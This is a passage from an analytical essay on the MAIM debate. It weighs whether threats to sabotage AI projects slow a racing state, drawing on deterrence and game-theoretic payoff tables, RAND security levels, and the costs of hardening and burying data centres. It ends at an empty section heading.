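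### Stopping may cost as much as being sabotaged

A state has little reason to give in to a threat if doing so would leave it no better off than defying it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published in the same month as the MAIM proposal, argues that halting AI development would involve "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state would lose its programme either way. It might as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

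Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage beside Abecassis's argument and answer both in the same way. They could have added that the two losses are equal only if the threat covers the whole AI programme. A rival that gives up only an intelligence recursion keeps all its data centres, while a successful strike would destroy some of them, so it would lose much less by stopping than by being sabotaged.

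The RAND objection to the discouragement claim is stronger where the racer believes that any limit on its work means losing the race. Such a racer can always race without protection. At worst it loses the programme, which it would also have lost by stopping. It therefore has no reason to give up, however expensive hardening becomes.

The burden claim still holds, but within limits. In the decision model, the RAND view amounts to setting the value of holding back at zero. Racing without protection is worth 20, and racing with hardening that costs 35 is worth 25, so the racer hardens and continues. If hardening cost more than 40, the racer would leave its project exposed and go on at full speed. A threatener facing this kind of opponent therefore benefits from raising the cost of protection only up to 40.

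Two of the three critics have also proposed alternatives that depend less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint.

### The threatener may be afraid of retaliation

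Wildeford and Delaney's most serious worry is that the racer could deter the saboteur. The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider this before launching a cyberattack on an American AI project, and a missile strike would be riskier still. Its leaders might accept some chance of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

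Delaney's later review for IAPS adds that China seems to have no way to show that its missiles with the range to reach American data centres carry conventional warheads, so the United States might mistake a limited strike for a nuclear one. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the two countries leading AI development both have nuclear weapons, and they doubt whether cyberattacks, the safer choice, would be enough.

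Hendrycks and Khoja answer part of this objection with a moral argument. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this better describes the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect other governments to accept it as self-defence once the danger is better understood, just as governments came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the ethics, but a nuclear power might retaliate against an attack on its territory even if the attacker felt justified.

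Their more practical answer is that MAIM does not require the racer to know who attacked it. If cooling systems fail or a training run goes wrong, the racer may not be sure whom to punish. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands also already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology, so these lower steps need no major political decision. But anonymous sabotage is a poor way to send a message, because a racer that does not know who damaged its data centre, or whether anyone did, cannot easily work out which activity it is supposed to stop.

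A reader commenting on Delaney's article suggested that retaliation might remain limited, because American hawks could respond to Chinese sabotage by calling for more American sabotage of Chinese AI, which would be easier to justify than war. This makes the threat of low-level attacks more credible, but does little to make the threat of missile strikes credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite American hints of a nuclear response to cyberattacks as an example of an imprecise threat that deters. This example somewhat weakens their case, because Wildeford and Delaney use much the same threat to argue against MAIM. If vague nuclear threats protect the American power grid, they may protect American data centres too.

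This objection applies to some kinds of hardening more than others. A racer that trusts its nuclear weapons to deter missile strikes has little reason to bury data centres or surround them with air defences. It still has reason to guard against hackers and disloyal staff, because covert sabotage is harder to deter by threatening retaliation. But it would want much of that protection anyway to prevent theft, so only the protection it added beyond that could be attributed to the threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney also mention that the United States could combine hardening with a promise of massive retaliation, and that each would then reinforce the other.

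### Gradual progress and unclear lines

AI development has no event as clear as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a racer could use "salami slicing", advancing in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Abecassis thinks MAIM's main problem is the lack of a clear line that outsiders can monitor.

It is hard to draw a line partly because AI systems improve at many things at once. In MIRI's example, a developer that trains a better programming model has probably also produced a better AI researcher, without starting a separate project that a rival could forbid. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. They can also make it considerably more capable after the main training, through further training or software that lets it act more independently. A foreign government must also follow all this from a distance.

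Abecassis also argues that the original proposal is circular. Under that proposal, the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, but the state needs those inspections to know when to carry out its threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening ordinary AI projects, or targets unrelated to AI, until its rival let inspectors in. He thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail.

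Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an imprecise line can deter and that mild sabotage can show where it lies. They also compare such a line to the law, which constrains people with undefined terms like "reasonable". The IAPS review notes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever fire.

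These comparisons help, but in all of them the target knows roughly how close it is to trouble. A pilot knows where the border is, whereas a developer may not know whether its next model will be able to do research on its own. The side making the threat knows even less, and both might find out only after the developer has crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that inspections could eventually support earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, drawn around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily, but these lines would delay some of the benefits of AI. The two sides are closer on this point than their general disagreement suggests, although the proponents hope to permit more development than Abecassis would.

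Uncertainty about what would trigger an attack has mixed effects on the claim that defending against sabotage slows a rival. A rival that cannot predict when an attack might come has a reason to start protecting itself early. But gradual progress gives it time to do so with little disruption, for example by building better security into each new data centre instead of interrupting work to rebuild the old ones.

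### One analyst's odds

Delaney has tried to put a number on the whole dispute. In the IAPS review, he assumes that the United States is the racer and China the threatener, and gives his confidence in three premises:

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
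| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly by much longer. The estimate is one analyst's judgement, and the separate figures are not based on data. People who commented on the article disagreed in both directions. One put the first premise at 90 per cent and thought China almost certain to use milder forms of sabotage, which raised the total for a low-level version of MAIM to about 60 per cent. Another thought it unlikely that China's ageing leaders would be so sure of losing power, and much less likely that they would risk a war over it.

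The 25 per cent is also not an estimate of the burden claim. By Delaney's definition, a six-month delay has already happened once the second premise holds, and the chance of reaching that point is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The United States does not back down in two-fifths of those cases, or about 17 per cent of the total. In these cases it is Hendrycks and Khoja's determined racer, and Delaney lists ways it might continue, such as hardening data centres underground and spreading training over many sites. He adds that defending against sabotage would take so much time, effort and money that China might catch up.

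But Delaney's second premise requires China to act. If China only threatened, and the United States lost eight months preparing defences against an attack that never came, that premise would be false and his total would not include the delay. His estimate could therefore be exactly right and still not show whether a threat alone slows a rival.

The commenter who gave the higher figure expected a few years of persistent cyberattacks, after which the arrangement would break down in one of two ways. Training could become cheap enough for a state to hide. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. Or hardening could become too effective, especially if AI systems learned to check all their own code and a project no longer needed human staff whom a rival could recruit. China might then be unwilling to escalate to missiles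 and decide that its best option was to speed up its own programme.

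## The case that hardening makes the race safer

Many critics of sabotage threats recommend the same protection that such threats would force a racer to adopt, because they see it as a way to prevent war. A vulnerable AI project gives a frightened rival a reason to attack soon, before the project succeeds or acquires defences. If the project could survive an attack, the rival would gain little by attacking and could wait.

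The figures from the earlier model of the racer's decision can also describe the threatener's. Sabotage succeeds with probability 0.6 against an unhardened project and 0.2 against a hardened one. Suppose an attack lowers the threatener's payoff by 40, mostly through the risk of retaliation.

| Value to the threatener of disabling the project | Project | Calculation | Payoff from attacking | Threatener's best choice |
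|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Exposed | 0.6 × 100 − 40 | 20 | Attack |
| 100 | Hardened | 0.2 × 100 − 40 | −20 | Wait |
| 300 | Hardened | 0.2 × 300 − 40 | 20 | Attack |

In the first two rows, hardening turns a worthwhile attack into a losing one. In the third, the threatener attacks despite the hardening because it thinks its independence is at stake. Relying on hardening to keep the peace means assuming that the stakes will stay lower than this.

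The construction period is also dangerous. A threatener that sees a racer start to build defences may attack before they are finished, because it knows that an attack worth 20 today will not be worth making afterwards. The racer could reduce this danger by adding protection gradually, or by offering reassurance while it builds.

### The lesson of survivable nuclear forces

This view draws on how nuclear forces changed during the Cold War. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, the political scientist Karl Mueller recalled that many people in the 1950s feared a surprise nuclear attack. By the late 1960s, far more of each superpower's arsenal could survive one, so each government could be reasonably confident that the other could not disarm it by striking first, and crises became less intense. His colleague David Frelinger, a former nuclear analyst, added that leaders could survive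 an error or a misunderstanding because they no longer had to make an all-or-nothing decision immediately.

Mazarr thinks mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make the threat of striking first permanent. He admits that both superpowers sometimes looked for a way to fight and win a nuclear war, but says their senior leaders always recognised that large-scale strikes were futile.

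"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, draws the opposite lesson from the same period, since its model is a treaty that limited missile defences. Both lessons can be right about nuclear weapons. Protecting the missiles that a state would use to retaliate makes a first strike against it pointless, while protecting its cities might tempt it to strike first. The dispute is over whether a data centre is more like the missiles or the cities. A missile that survives an attack can only be used to retaliate, but an AI project that survives can continue and may produce something that leaves the attacker defenceless. Hardening the project therefore reassures a rival only if the rival expects to stay safe even when the project succeeds.

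Nuclear weapons might keep the weaker state safe. Carnegie Endowment fellow Sam Winter-Levy and a former White House official argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that even a large lead in AI could not let a state impose its will completely on a rival that can still answer with a devastating nuclear strike. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, argues that nuclear weapons only buy time, because a state without comparable AI could not improve its forces fast enough to keep them safe and would eventually lose its power. If that is right, the weaker state still has a reason, early on, to attack a hardened project.

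### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller apply the nuclear lesson to American policy. In nuclear strategy, resilience meant being able to ride out an attack without having to respond at once. They extend the idea to the whole transition to advanced AI, which they compare to going down unmapped rapids, where much of the task is to survive. They think governments have only limited influence over the technology's speed or direction.

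Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, Rideout, has two main parts. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack could not easily disrupt its progress, and it would develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The second part addresses the weakness in the third row of the table, because a state that can counter its rival's weapons has less to fear from the rival's AI and so less reason to attack it. Frelinger and Mueller do not present Rideout as a way to win the race or slow it down.

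*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post that deserves some caution, gives a more detailed account. It lists the measures as hardening, dispersal and redundancy of infrastructure, protection for key staff, and two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. According to the post, Frelinger and Mueller reject pre-emptive attacks on AI infrastructure because the attacks could set off catastrophic escalation, and they doubt that a state could tell when its rival was close to AGI.

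The anonymous reviewer finds it inconsistent to doubt this and then propose an intelligence centre to watch for dangerous uses of AI. It is less inconsistent than it looks, because a government needs much less certainty to start work on a countermeasure than to bomb a data centre, and a countermeasure prompted by a false alarm wastes some money rather than starting a war.

The reviewer's complaint about the resources Rideout needs is more serious. Frelinger and Mueller reportedly call it a "relatively low-cost strategy", but the reviewer thinks it would need heavy investment, take engineers away from other work and make computing less efficient. Neither view comes with a figure. The disagreement matters beyond Rideout because the burden claim, that defending against sabotage slows a rival, also depends on how many resources hardening takes. If it takes few, the threat of sabotage will hardly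 slow anyone, but if it takes many, Rideout would slow the American progress it is meant to protect.

### Mazarr's restraint and resilience

Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its whole society more resilient. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, which is broader than making an attack fail. Mazarr's version includes hiding and dispersing AI sites, defending them against physical and virtual attack, and keeping spare capacity. It also covers the power grid and other critical infrastructure, disaster recovery and public training. He doesn't estimate what any of this would cost.

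He objects to sabotage threats partly on practical grounds. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Promising not to attack would therefore mean giving up an option he considers nearly worthless. Hendrycks and Khoja think smaller acts of sabotage could work, so for them the promise would be a larger concession.

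Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one side complete dominance. If he is right, the stakes stay low enough for hardening to work. He accepts that this would change if a single profound threshold appeared. An intelligence recursion might be one, and a promise of restraint would then come under strain when both sides most needed it.

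Two models from RAND suggest that a promise not to sabotage would be hard to keep. Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual restraint gives the two countries the highest growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever its rival does, so both end up doing it. Hardening could help by making sabotage less rewarding, so that keeping the promise would require less trust.

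The second model, in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, concerns restraint in AI development itself. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it chooses to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. The threat of punishing cheats also weakens as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish them.

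Combining reassurance with concealment is difficult, because hiding a data centre makes it safer from attack but much less useful for reassuring others. Hardware that confirms what a chip is doing without revealing the details might ease the problem, and RAND recommends investing in such methods. Walls and air defences interfere less with reassurance, since a state can defend a site and still let inspectors in.

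### Protection against theft

A racer would have reason to harden its project even if no other state threatened it, because anyone who steals the model weights can run the system without paying to train it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that AI with the skills of a hacker or a virologist could spread to people who want to cause a catastrophe. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on more than 100 interviews with specialists, including former cyber-operatives and executives at AI laboratories, found severe weaknesses in the security of frontier AI. It concluded that the United States must fix them to keep a lasting lead over China, whether or not it runs a national project.

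Some security measures can prevent theft but leave the project open to sabotage, because a thief has to get a copy out of the building, while a saboteur only has to make something inside it fail.

| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how much data can leave the site | Makes copying the weights slow and conspicuous | Very little |
| Encrypted weights that few people can access | Strong protection | Little, except against tampering with the weights |
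| Staff vetting and isolation from outside networks | Strong protection | Blocks much covert sabotage, but not missiles |
| Work and spare equipment spread over several sites | May help thieves, by giving them more places to steal from | Helps the project survive an attack |
| Burial and air defences | Very little | Protects against strikes |

The first two measures serve an aim that MAIM's proponents share with their critics, and they barely weaken deterrence under MAIM. The last two matter almost only in the contest between states. Vetting and isolation are the difficult case, because a racer that adopts them to stop criminals also shuts out a foreign agency's saboteurs.

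Excellent security against theft could make sabotage more likely by leaving a rival state no other way to keep up. A state that can steal its rival's best model has less need to destroy anything. A defender of MAIM, commenting on the article by Wildeford and Delaney, said that stealing weights is arguably a form of maiming, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. Delaney makes a similar point in a review for IAPS, but cautions that China has fewer chips and might fall behind even with the same models.

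The MAIM proposal gives priority to the middle security levels, which would roughly mean keeping out terrorists while letting foreign spies in. Terrorists might still get the weights, because a state that steals them may guard them badly, and a terrorist group could then steal them from that state.

### When only missiles are left

The most worrying argument against hardening is that it could leave rivals with no option but missile strikes, as *Against racing to AGI* warns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI could bring this about, because a large project could use many AI systems to repair flaws in its software while better surveillance caught human saboteurs. The danger would exist even if only one rival lost its covert options, provided that it saw no other way to survive.

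They also observe that cyberattacks have seldom done severe, targeted damage, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. This slightly weakens their own warning, because if covert sabotage cannot do enough damage today, missiles are already the only serious threat and hardening removes less of an alternative to them.

Separating covert sabotage from missile strikes shows when the warning applies. Suppose the threatener gains 100 by disabling the project, but loses 10 if it uses covert sabotage or 60 if it uses a missile strike, because a strike risks war.

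| Racer's protection | Payoff from covert sabotage | Payoff from a missile strike | Threatener's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 | 0.7 × 100 − 60 = 10 | Covert sabotage |
| Against covert sabotage only | 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 | 0.7 × 100 − 60 = 10 | Missile strike |
| Against both | 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 | 0.3 × 100 − 60 = −30 | No attack |

Partial protection gives the worst result here. It is also the kind a racer is most likely to have, because computer security is useful against thieves and a buried data centre is hard to build. But if the cost of a missile strike were above 70, protection against covert sabotage would be enough to prevent any attack.

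A threat of retaliation could be enough to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney's alternative to MAIM combines hardening with such a threat. The United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, and would make it hard for an enemy to judge how advanced its AI was or where to strike. They call this risky, but think it keeps open the chance of a decisive American victory and is not obviously more dangerous than MAIM without firm agreements about what would provoke an attack.

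Retaliation is a weaker threat against covert sabotage because the attacker is harder to identify. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acted as American policymakers while China stirred up unrest over AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to establish who was responsible and decide on a response in time for it to be useful. The racer would have to depend on its defences against attacks like these.

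Concealment is the weakest part of the plan. It might save a data centre from a well-informed enemy, but an enemy that has to guess may fire at the wrong building or strike earlier than it needs to. Mazarr's recommendation to hide sites carries the same risk.

Delaney's review shows how far the choice between MAIM and racing affects practical decisions. He lists policies that would suit each preference:

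| If MAIM is better than American racing | If American racing is better than MAIM |
|---|---|
| Build data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian sites | Harden data centres in advance and invest in training spread over many sites |
| Do not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity | Commit credibly to severe retaliation for sabotage |
| Make China more aware of the risks of racing, and more worried about them | Reassure China that the United States does not plan to crush it |
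| Prepare war plans for halting a rival's AI development | |

In the left column, weaker cybersecurity preserves the milder forms of sabotage, so a rival has less need of missiles. Remote sites would limit deaths in a missile strike, but they also make a strike easier to contemplate. The right column lists hardening as a policy for people who want to race. Mazarr and *Rideout* fit neither column well, because they recommend hardening but not an all-out race. A foreign government that saw only the construction could not easily tell whether their view or the racers' had prevailed in Washington.

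Delaney thinks some work is worthwhile on either view, including research on verifying agreements and on keeping AI systems under control.

### How a threat could speed up the race

A threat of sabotage may also make a racer go faster, for example by prompting its government to take control. Once another state treats a company's data centres as military targets, the company's own government has a reason to take charge of their defence, and perhaps of the whole project. The earlier model of military strikes showed how much a government might gain by pooling a country's hardware in one project. In the RAND interview *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), RAND vice-president Jim Mitre warned that an American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might spur China to race, and a takeover that began as protection could have the same effect.

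The threat of sabotage may also persuade a government to raise a project's budget by more than hardening requires. Suppose a project has 24 months of work left and hardening adds 4 months, but the extra money pays for enough staff and chips to make research 25 per cent faster. The work then takes 24 ÷ 1.25 = 19.2 months, plus 4 for hardening, or 23.2 in all, so the project reaches superintelligence more than three weeks earlier than it would have without the threat. In practice, extra money might buy less speed than this, especially if chips are scarce.

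Secrecy probably slows researchers down, because they cannot share ideas, and it makes their work harder for rivals to copy. But a rival that can no longer see what a project is doing may assume the worst and hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that secrecy conflicts with the openness needed for public debate, so fewer people at home could object if the project took dangerous short cuts.

The racer may also try to finish before the attack comes. Mazarr argues that a side that reaches superintelligence before being hit could then stop the other from striking. A racer that believes this might rely on speed for protection and skip the slow work of hardening. If the racer makes threats of its own, its rival could hurry too. When Root added the possibility of pre-emptive strikes to his model, the incentive to compete grew and the situation became less stable.

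In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI had started. They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many companies released their model weights openly. They worried that a state could start the race it feared by racing itself. They still expected mutual deterrence to slow both sides, because each would hold back to avoid sabotage. The acceleration described here is more likely when a racer has already decided not to hold back, which is the case the burden claim addresses.

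### If both sides harden

A threat that slows one side changes the race, but matching threats against both sides may not. Suppose the racer would reach superintelligence in 24 months and the threatener in 30, and that hardening adds 5 months to either programme. The racer's 6-month lead shrinks to 1 month if it alone hardens, but stays at 6 months if both do.

| Who hardens | Racer finishes | Threatener finishes | Racer's lead |
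|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Racer only | 29 months | 30 months | 1 month |
| Both | 29 months | 35 months | 6 months |

The threatener almost catches up if only the racer hardens, but gains no ground if both do. The outcome is similar if hardening slows research instead of adding a fixed delay. If both work at four-fifths of normal speed, the racer needs 30 months and the threatener 37.5. The lead is longer in months, but the threatener has still done 80 per cent of its work when the racer finishes, the same share as without hardening.

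Hardening gives both sides more time, which they could use to negotiate or to make their systems safer. *Against racing to AGI* explains that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems and use it in safety work before the next one replaces it. Slower development allows more of this work, unless the project pays for its guards and bunkers by cutting safety research. But hardening also makes each project harder to stop if it begins an intelligence recursion.

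The delays may not be equal, because a programme with a few enormous data centres may be harder to protect than one with many small sites. But a racer that resents losing its lead can threaten to sabotage its rival's programme in return. This costs much less than hardening its own programme, and if the rival takes the threat seriously, it will have to slow down too.

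## What it costs to harden an AI project, and how long it delays one

The burden claim is about the time hardening takes, but the money it takes is easier to count. The main types of hardening differ in how much time they take relative to their cost.

| Type of hardening | Protects mainly against | Mainly uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Hackers | Researchers' time |
| Staff vetting and compartments | Spies and staff who face bribery or blackmail | Researchers' time |
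| Supply-chain checks | Tampering with chips, software or training data | Years of preparation, then some researchers' time |
| Dispersal | An attack on any one site | Money and computing efficiency |
| Air defence | Drones, aircraft and some missiles | Money |
| Burial | Missile strikes | Construction time and money |

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for the report.

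| Level | Attackers that the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, compare the most capable kind of operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They wrote this draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading laboratories. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected some of the necessary work to take years. Thiergart's impression, given in her talk *Security* (2025), was that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and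 moving towards SL3 in May 2025.

The scale is of limited use here because it measures protection against theft. RAND's 2024 study considered only how an attacker might steal, copy or mimic model weights, so a laboratory could reach a high level and still lose months of work to a damaged power station. Thiergart and colleagues also want to stop attackers from corrupting or disabling a model, but their standard still lets a developer choose some of its building requirements according to whether it fears only theft or sabotage as well. The cost of SL5 is therefore a fair guide to the cost of keeping out covert saboteurs, though a poor one for surviving missiles.

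Much of this work also comes from a small group of people. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, was the lead author of the 2024 study and contributed to several later proposals, and the Task Force took its terminology from that study. People who want laboratories to adopt strong security have some reason to play down its costs, which makes their admission that the costs would be high more credible.

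### Network isolation

An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside world, so a hacker abroad needs an insider, a contaminated device or some other physical route to reach it. In the Task Force's design, researchers develop, train and use their most sensitive models on such a network. This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas for the machines that handle the weights directly. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, even if every other defence fails.

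Researchers would lose the most time in the enclaves. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, and developers must test and sign every program before it runs. A researcher who sees an odd result therefore can't change a line of code and try again at once, as they could in an ordinary laboratory. These rules affect training, fine-tuning and studying a model's inner workings, which all need direct access to the weights. The rules are less strict in the rest of the isolated network, where researchers and AI systems can run unreviewed experiments in confined environments.

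Screening outside data causes another delay. Staff must hold the data in a staging area while software checks it for material meant to corrupt a model and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so a racer could accept the delay and still train on poisoned data.

An air gap can also cut a laboratory off from its customers, who usually need to reach its models online. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a laboratory could keep running models for users at all under SL5. A racer close to an intelligence recursion might care less about this, because its best models would be worth more for doing research than for serving customers.

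The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from ordinary office networks may not cope with the volume of data in AI work. Security staff must also decide what to do when they suspect an intrusion. Containing one means losing computing time, so an operator that stops a training run for every suspicious signal could cause some of the delay the saboteur wanted.

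### Staff vetting and compartments

Vetting is meant to keep out people whom a foreign agency has planted, bribed or blackmailed. Compartments limit the damage when vetting fails, because each person can see and change only part of the project.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that American government clearances were too slow for the AI industry and that the strict compartmentalisation typical of secret programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She added that laboratories employ many foreign engineers they could not replace, and that few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert.

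The standard that she later helped to write is meant to avoid some of these problems. It replaces government clearances with five tiers of private background checks, and allows provisional access, with extra safeguards, while a check is under way, so an engineer need not sit idle for months. But only people in the highest tier may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times, so a repair that needs one technician occupies at least two people. The standard also leaves open whether private checks can ever be good enough. If they can't, the government would have to take part, and the slow clearances might return.

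Ideas are even harder to protect than weights, because an employee can give one away in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, including Nevo, apply the five levels to the techniques behind AI progress in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). They expect little burden at the first two levels and noticeable constraints at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation works. Level 4 sets strict rules on foreign travel, limits remote work to approved places, and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. It also requires staff to take holidays, because colleagues might notice something wrong while they are away. At level 5, staff might have to live on site, and nobody may work in more than one compartment. The compartment rule would prevent some researchers from doing their jobs properly, because AI research often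 combines ideas from several fields.

A racer that feared only sabotage would not need all of this. It could restrict who can alter a training run and still let researchers discuss their ideas informally. The heaviest restrictions protect secrets, so the threat of sabotage does not account for their full burden. The two problems overlap, though, because stolen secrets can help an attacker plan better sabotage, as Thiergart pointed out.

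### Supply-chain checks

A saboteur may find it easier to tamper with a chip or software before it reaches the data centre. At SL5, RAND would have laboratories make their own hardware and software or buy only from extremely reliable suppliers. The Task Force's standard requires laboratories to look for counterfeit parts, test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, and extend security requirements to their suppliers' suppliers.

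Inspection takes staff time, but waiting for better chips causes a longer delay. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Manufacturers have to include such features before they finalise a chip's design, so a laboratory must ask for them years in advance. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial manufacturers do not generally design chips to resist physical attacks. Spending more now would not fix these weaknesses in chips that a racer already owns.

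Research can continue during the wait. A racer can use its existing chips until better ones arrive and limit them to programs it has checked for ways to leak data, although this would complicate its software. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to bring the whole supply chain to the United States, so laboratories would need other safeguards to make up for the chain's weaknesses. The threatener would then have given the racer some extra work, but the racer would still be open to tampering.

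### Dispersal and air defence

Spreading a project over several sites protects it against an attack on any one of them, but it conflicts with network isolation. Training a large model normally requires its chips to exchange results continually, and long-distance links give hackers another place to attack. The standard therefore confines each weight enclave to one facility. If a transfer exceeds the enclave's data limit, staff must move the data by hand on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across distant sites infeasible, though they speculate that sites could instead exchange their results once a day by courier. A racer may therefore have to accept weaker protection against either hackers or missiles.

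Backup copies of a partly trained model limit the damage from sabotage, especially if a developer stores them in several places, but the Foundation for American Innovation notes that each is also a portable version of the model. A developer that fears sabotage more than theft should keep more copies. Keeping backups is one of the cheapest ways to harden a project, and it causes almost no delay. It helps less when sabotage goes unnoticed for weeks, because the recent copies will contain the damage too.

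Air defence takes very little of researchers' time. Its price depends on the number of sites and on what the enemy might fire at them, so a single figure for "a data centre" would be of little use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang state that above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Delaney, in his review of the MAIM debate, considers a more extreme attack in which several nuclear warheads explode high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics over a wide area. He writes that the United States probably could not intercept them all, and that the damage could set AI development back by years.

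A government might pay for a laboratory's air defence from its military budget, as it does for bases and ports. The laboratory would then lose no money or time, but the interceptors could not be used to defend anything else.

### The estimate for burying data centres

Burial offers better protection against missiles, and it is the only type of hardening the original MAIM proposal gives figures for. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that an underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years. They put total spending at several hundred billion dollars. They also expect cooling so large a supercomputer underground to be difficult, and point out that rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

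These figures are assertions. The passage cites no source for them and shows no calculation. It is possible to check whether the two statements about time agree with each other:

| Normal construction time | Time to build underground | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 to 5 years | 2 to 4 years |
| 2 years | 6 to 10 years | 4 to 8 years |

The estimate of "several additional years" is consistent with a normal construction time of about a year, but that is not evidence that burial takes three to five times as long.

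The money figure is harder to use because it covers the whole project, including AI chips the racer would have bought anyway. Suppose an underground project costs $300 billion. If the same project would cost $280 billion above ground, burial adds $20 billion, but if it would cost $150 billion, burial doubles the price. Only the extra amount is a cost of hardening, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not give it. An engineering estimate would need to take a data centre of a stated size and price the excavation, cooling and power supply separately.

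In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for an American government programme, Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding", but he doesn't show how he reached that figure either. His facilities would not necessarily be underground or contain the world's largest supercomputer, so his estimate and the MAIM figure could both be right, but his doesn't confirm the other.

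If building a bunker took several extra years, the racer could keep training models above ground in the meantime and accept the risk of attack. Construction would delay the racer by all of those years only if it refused to continue without protection. A threatener that wants that full delay must make the racer believe an attack is likely before the bunker is finished.

The racer might also outgrow the bunker. If the computing power used for training grows fivefold a year, it grows 125-fold in three years. The number of chips would rise by much less, because better chips and longer training runs account for part of that growth. Still, a bunker that suits today's largest project could be far too small by the time it opened, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think fitting ten times as many chips into one would be prohibitively difficult. To avoid this, the racer would have to pay in advance for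 space it could not yet use.

A smaller shelter avoids some of these problems. Nevo suggests starting with prototype facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch, and that could house a model if protecting it turned out to be critical. If a racer buried a facility like this, its best model would survive an attack, although large-scale training might not.

### The sums against current spending

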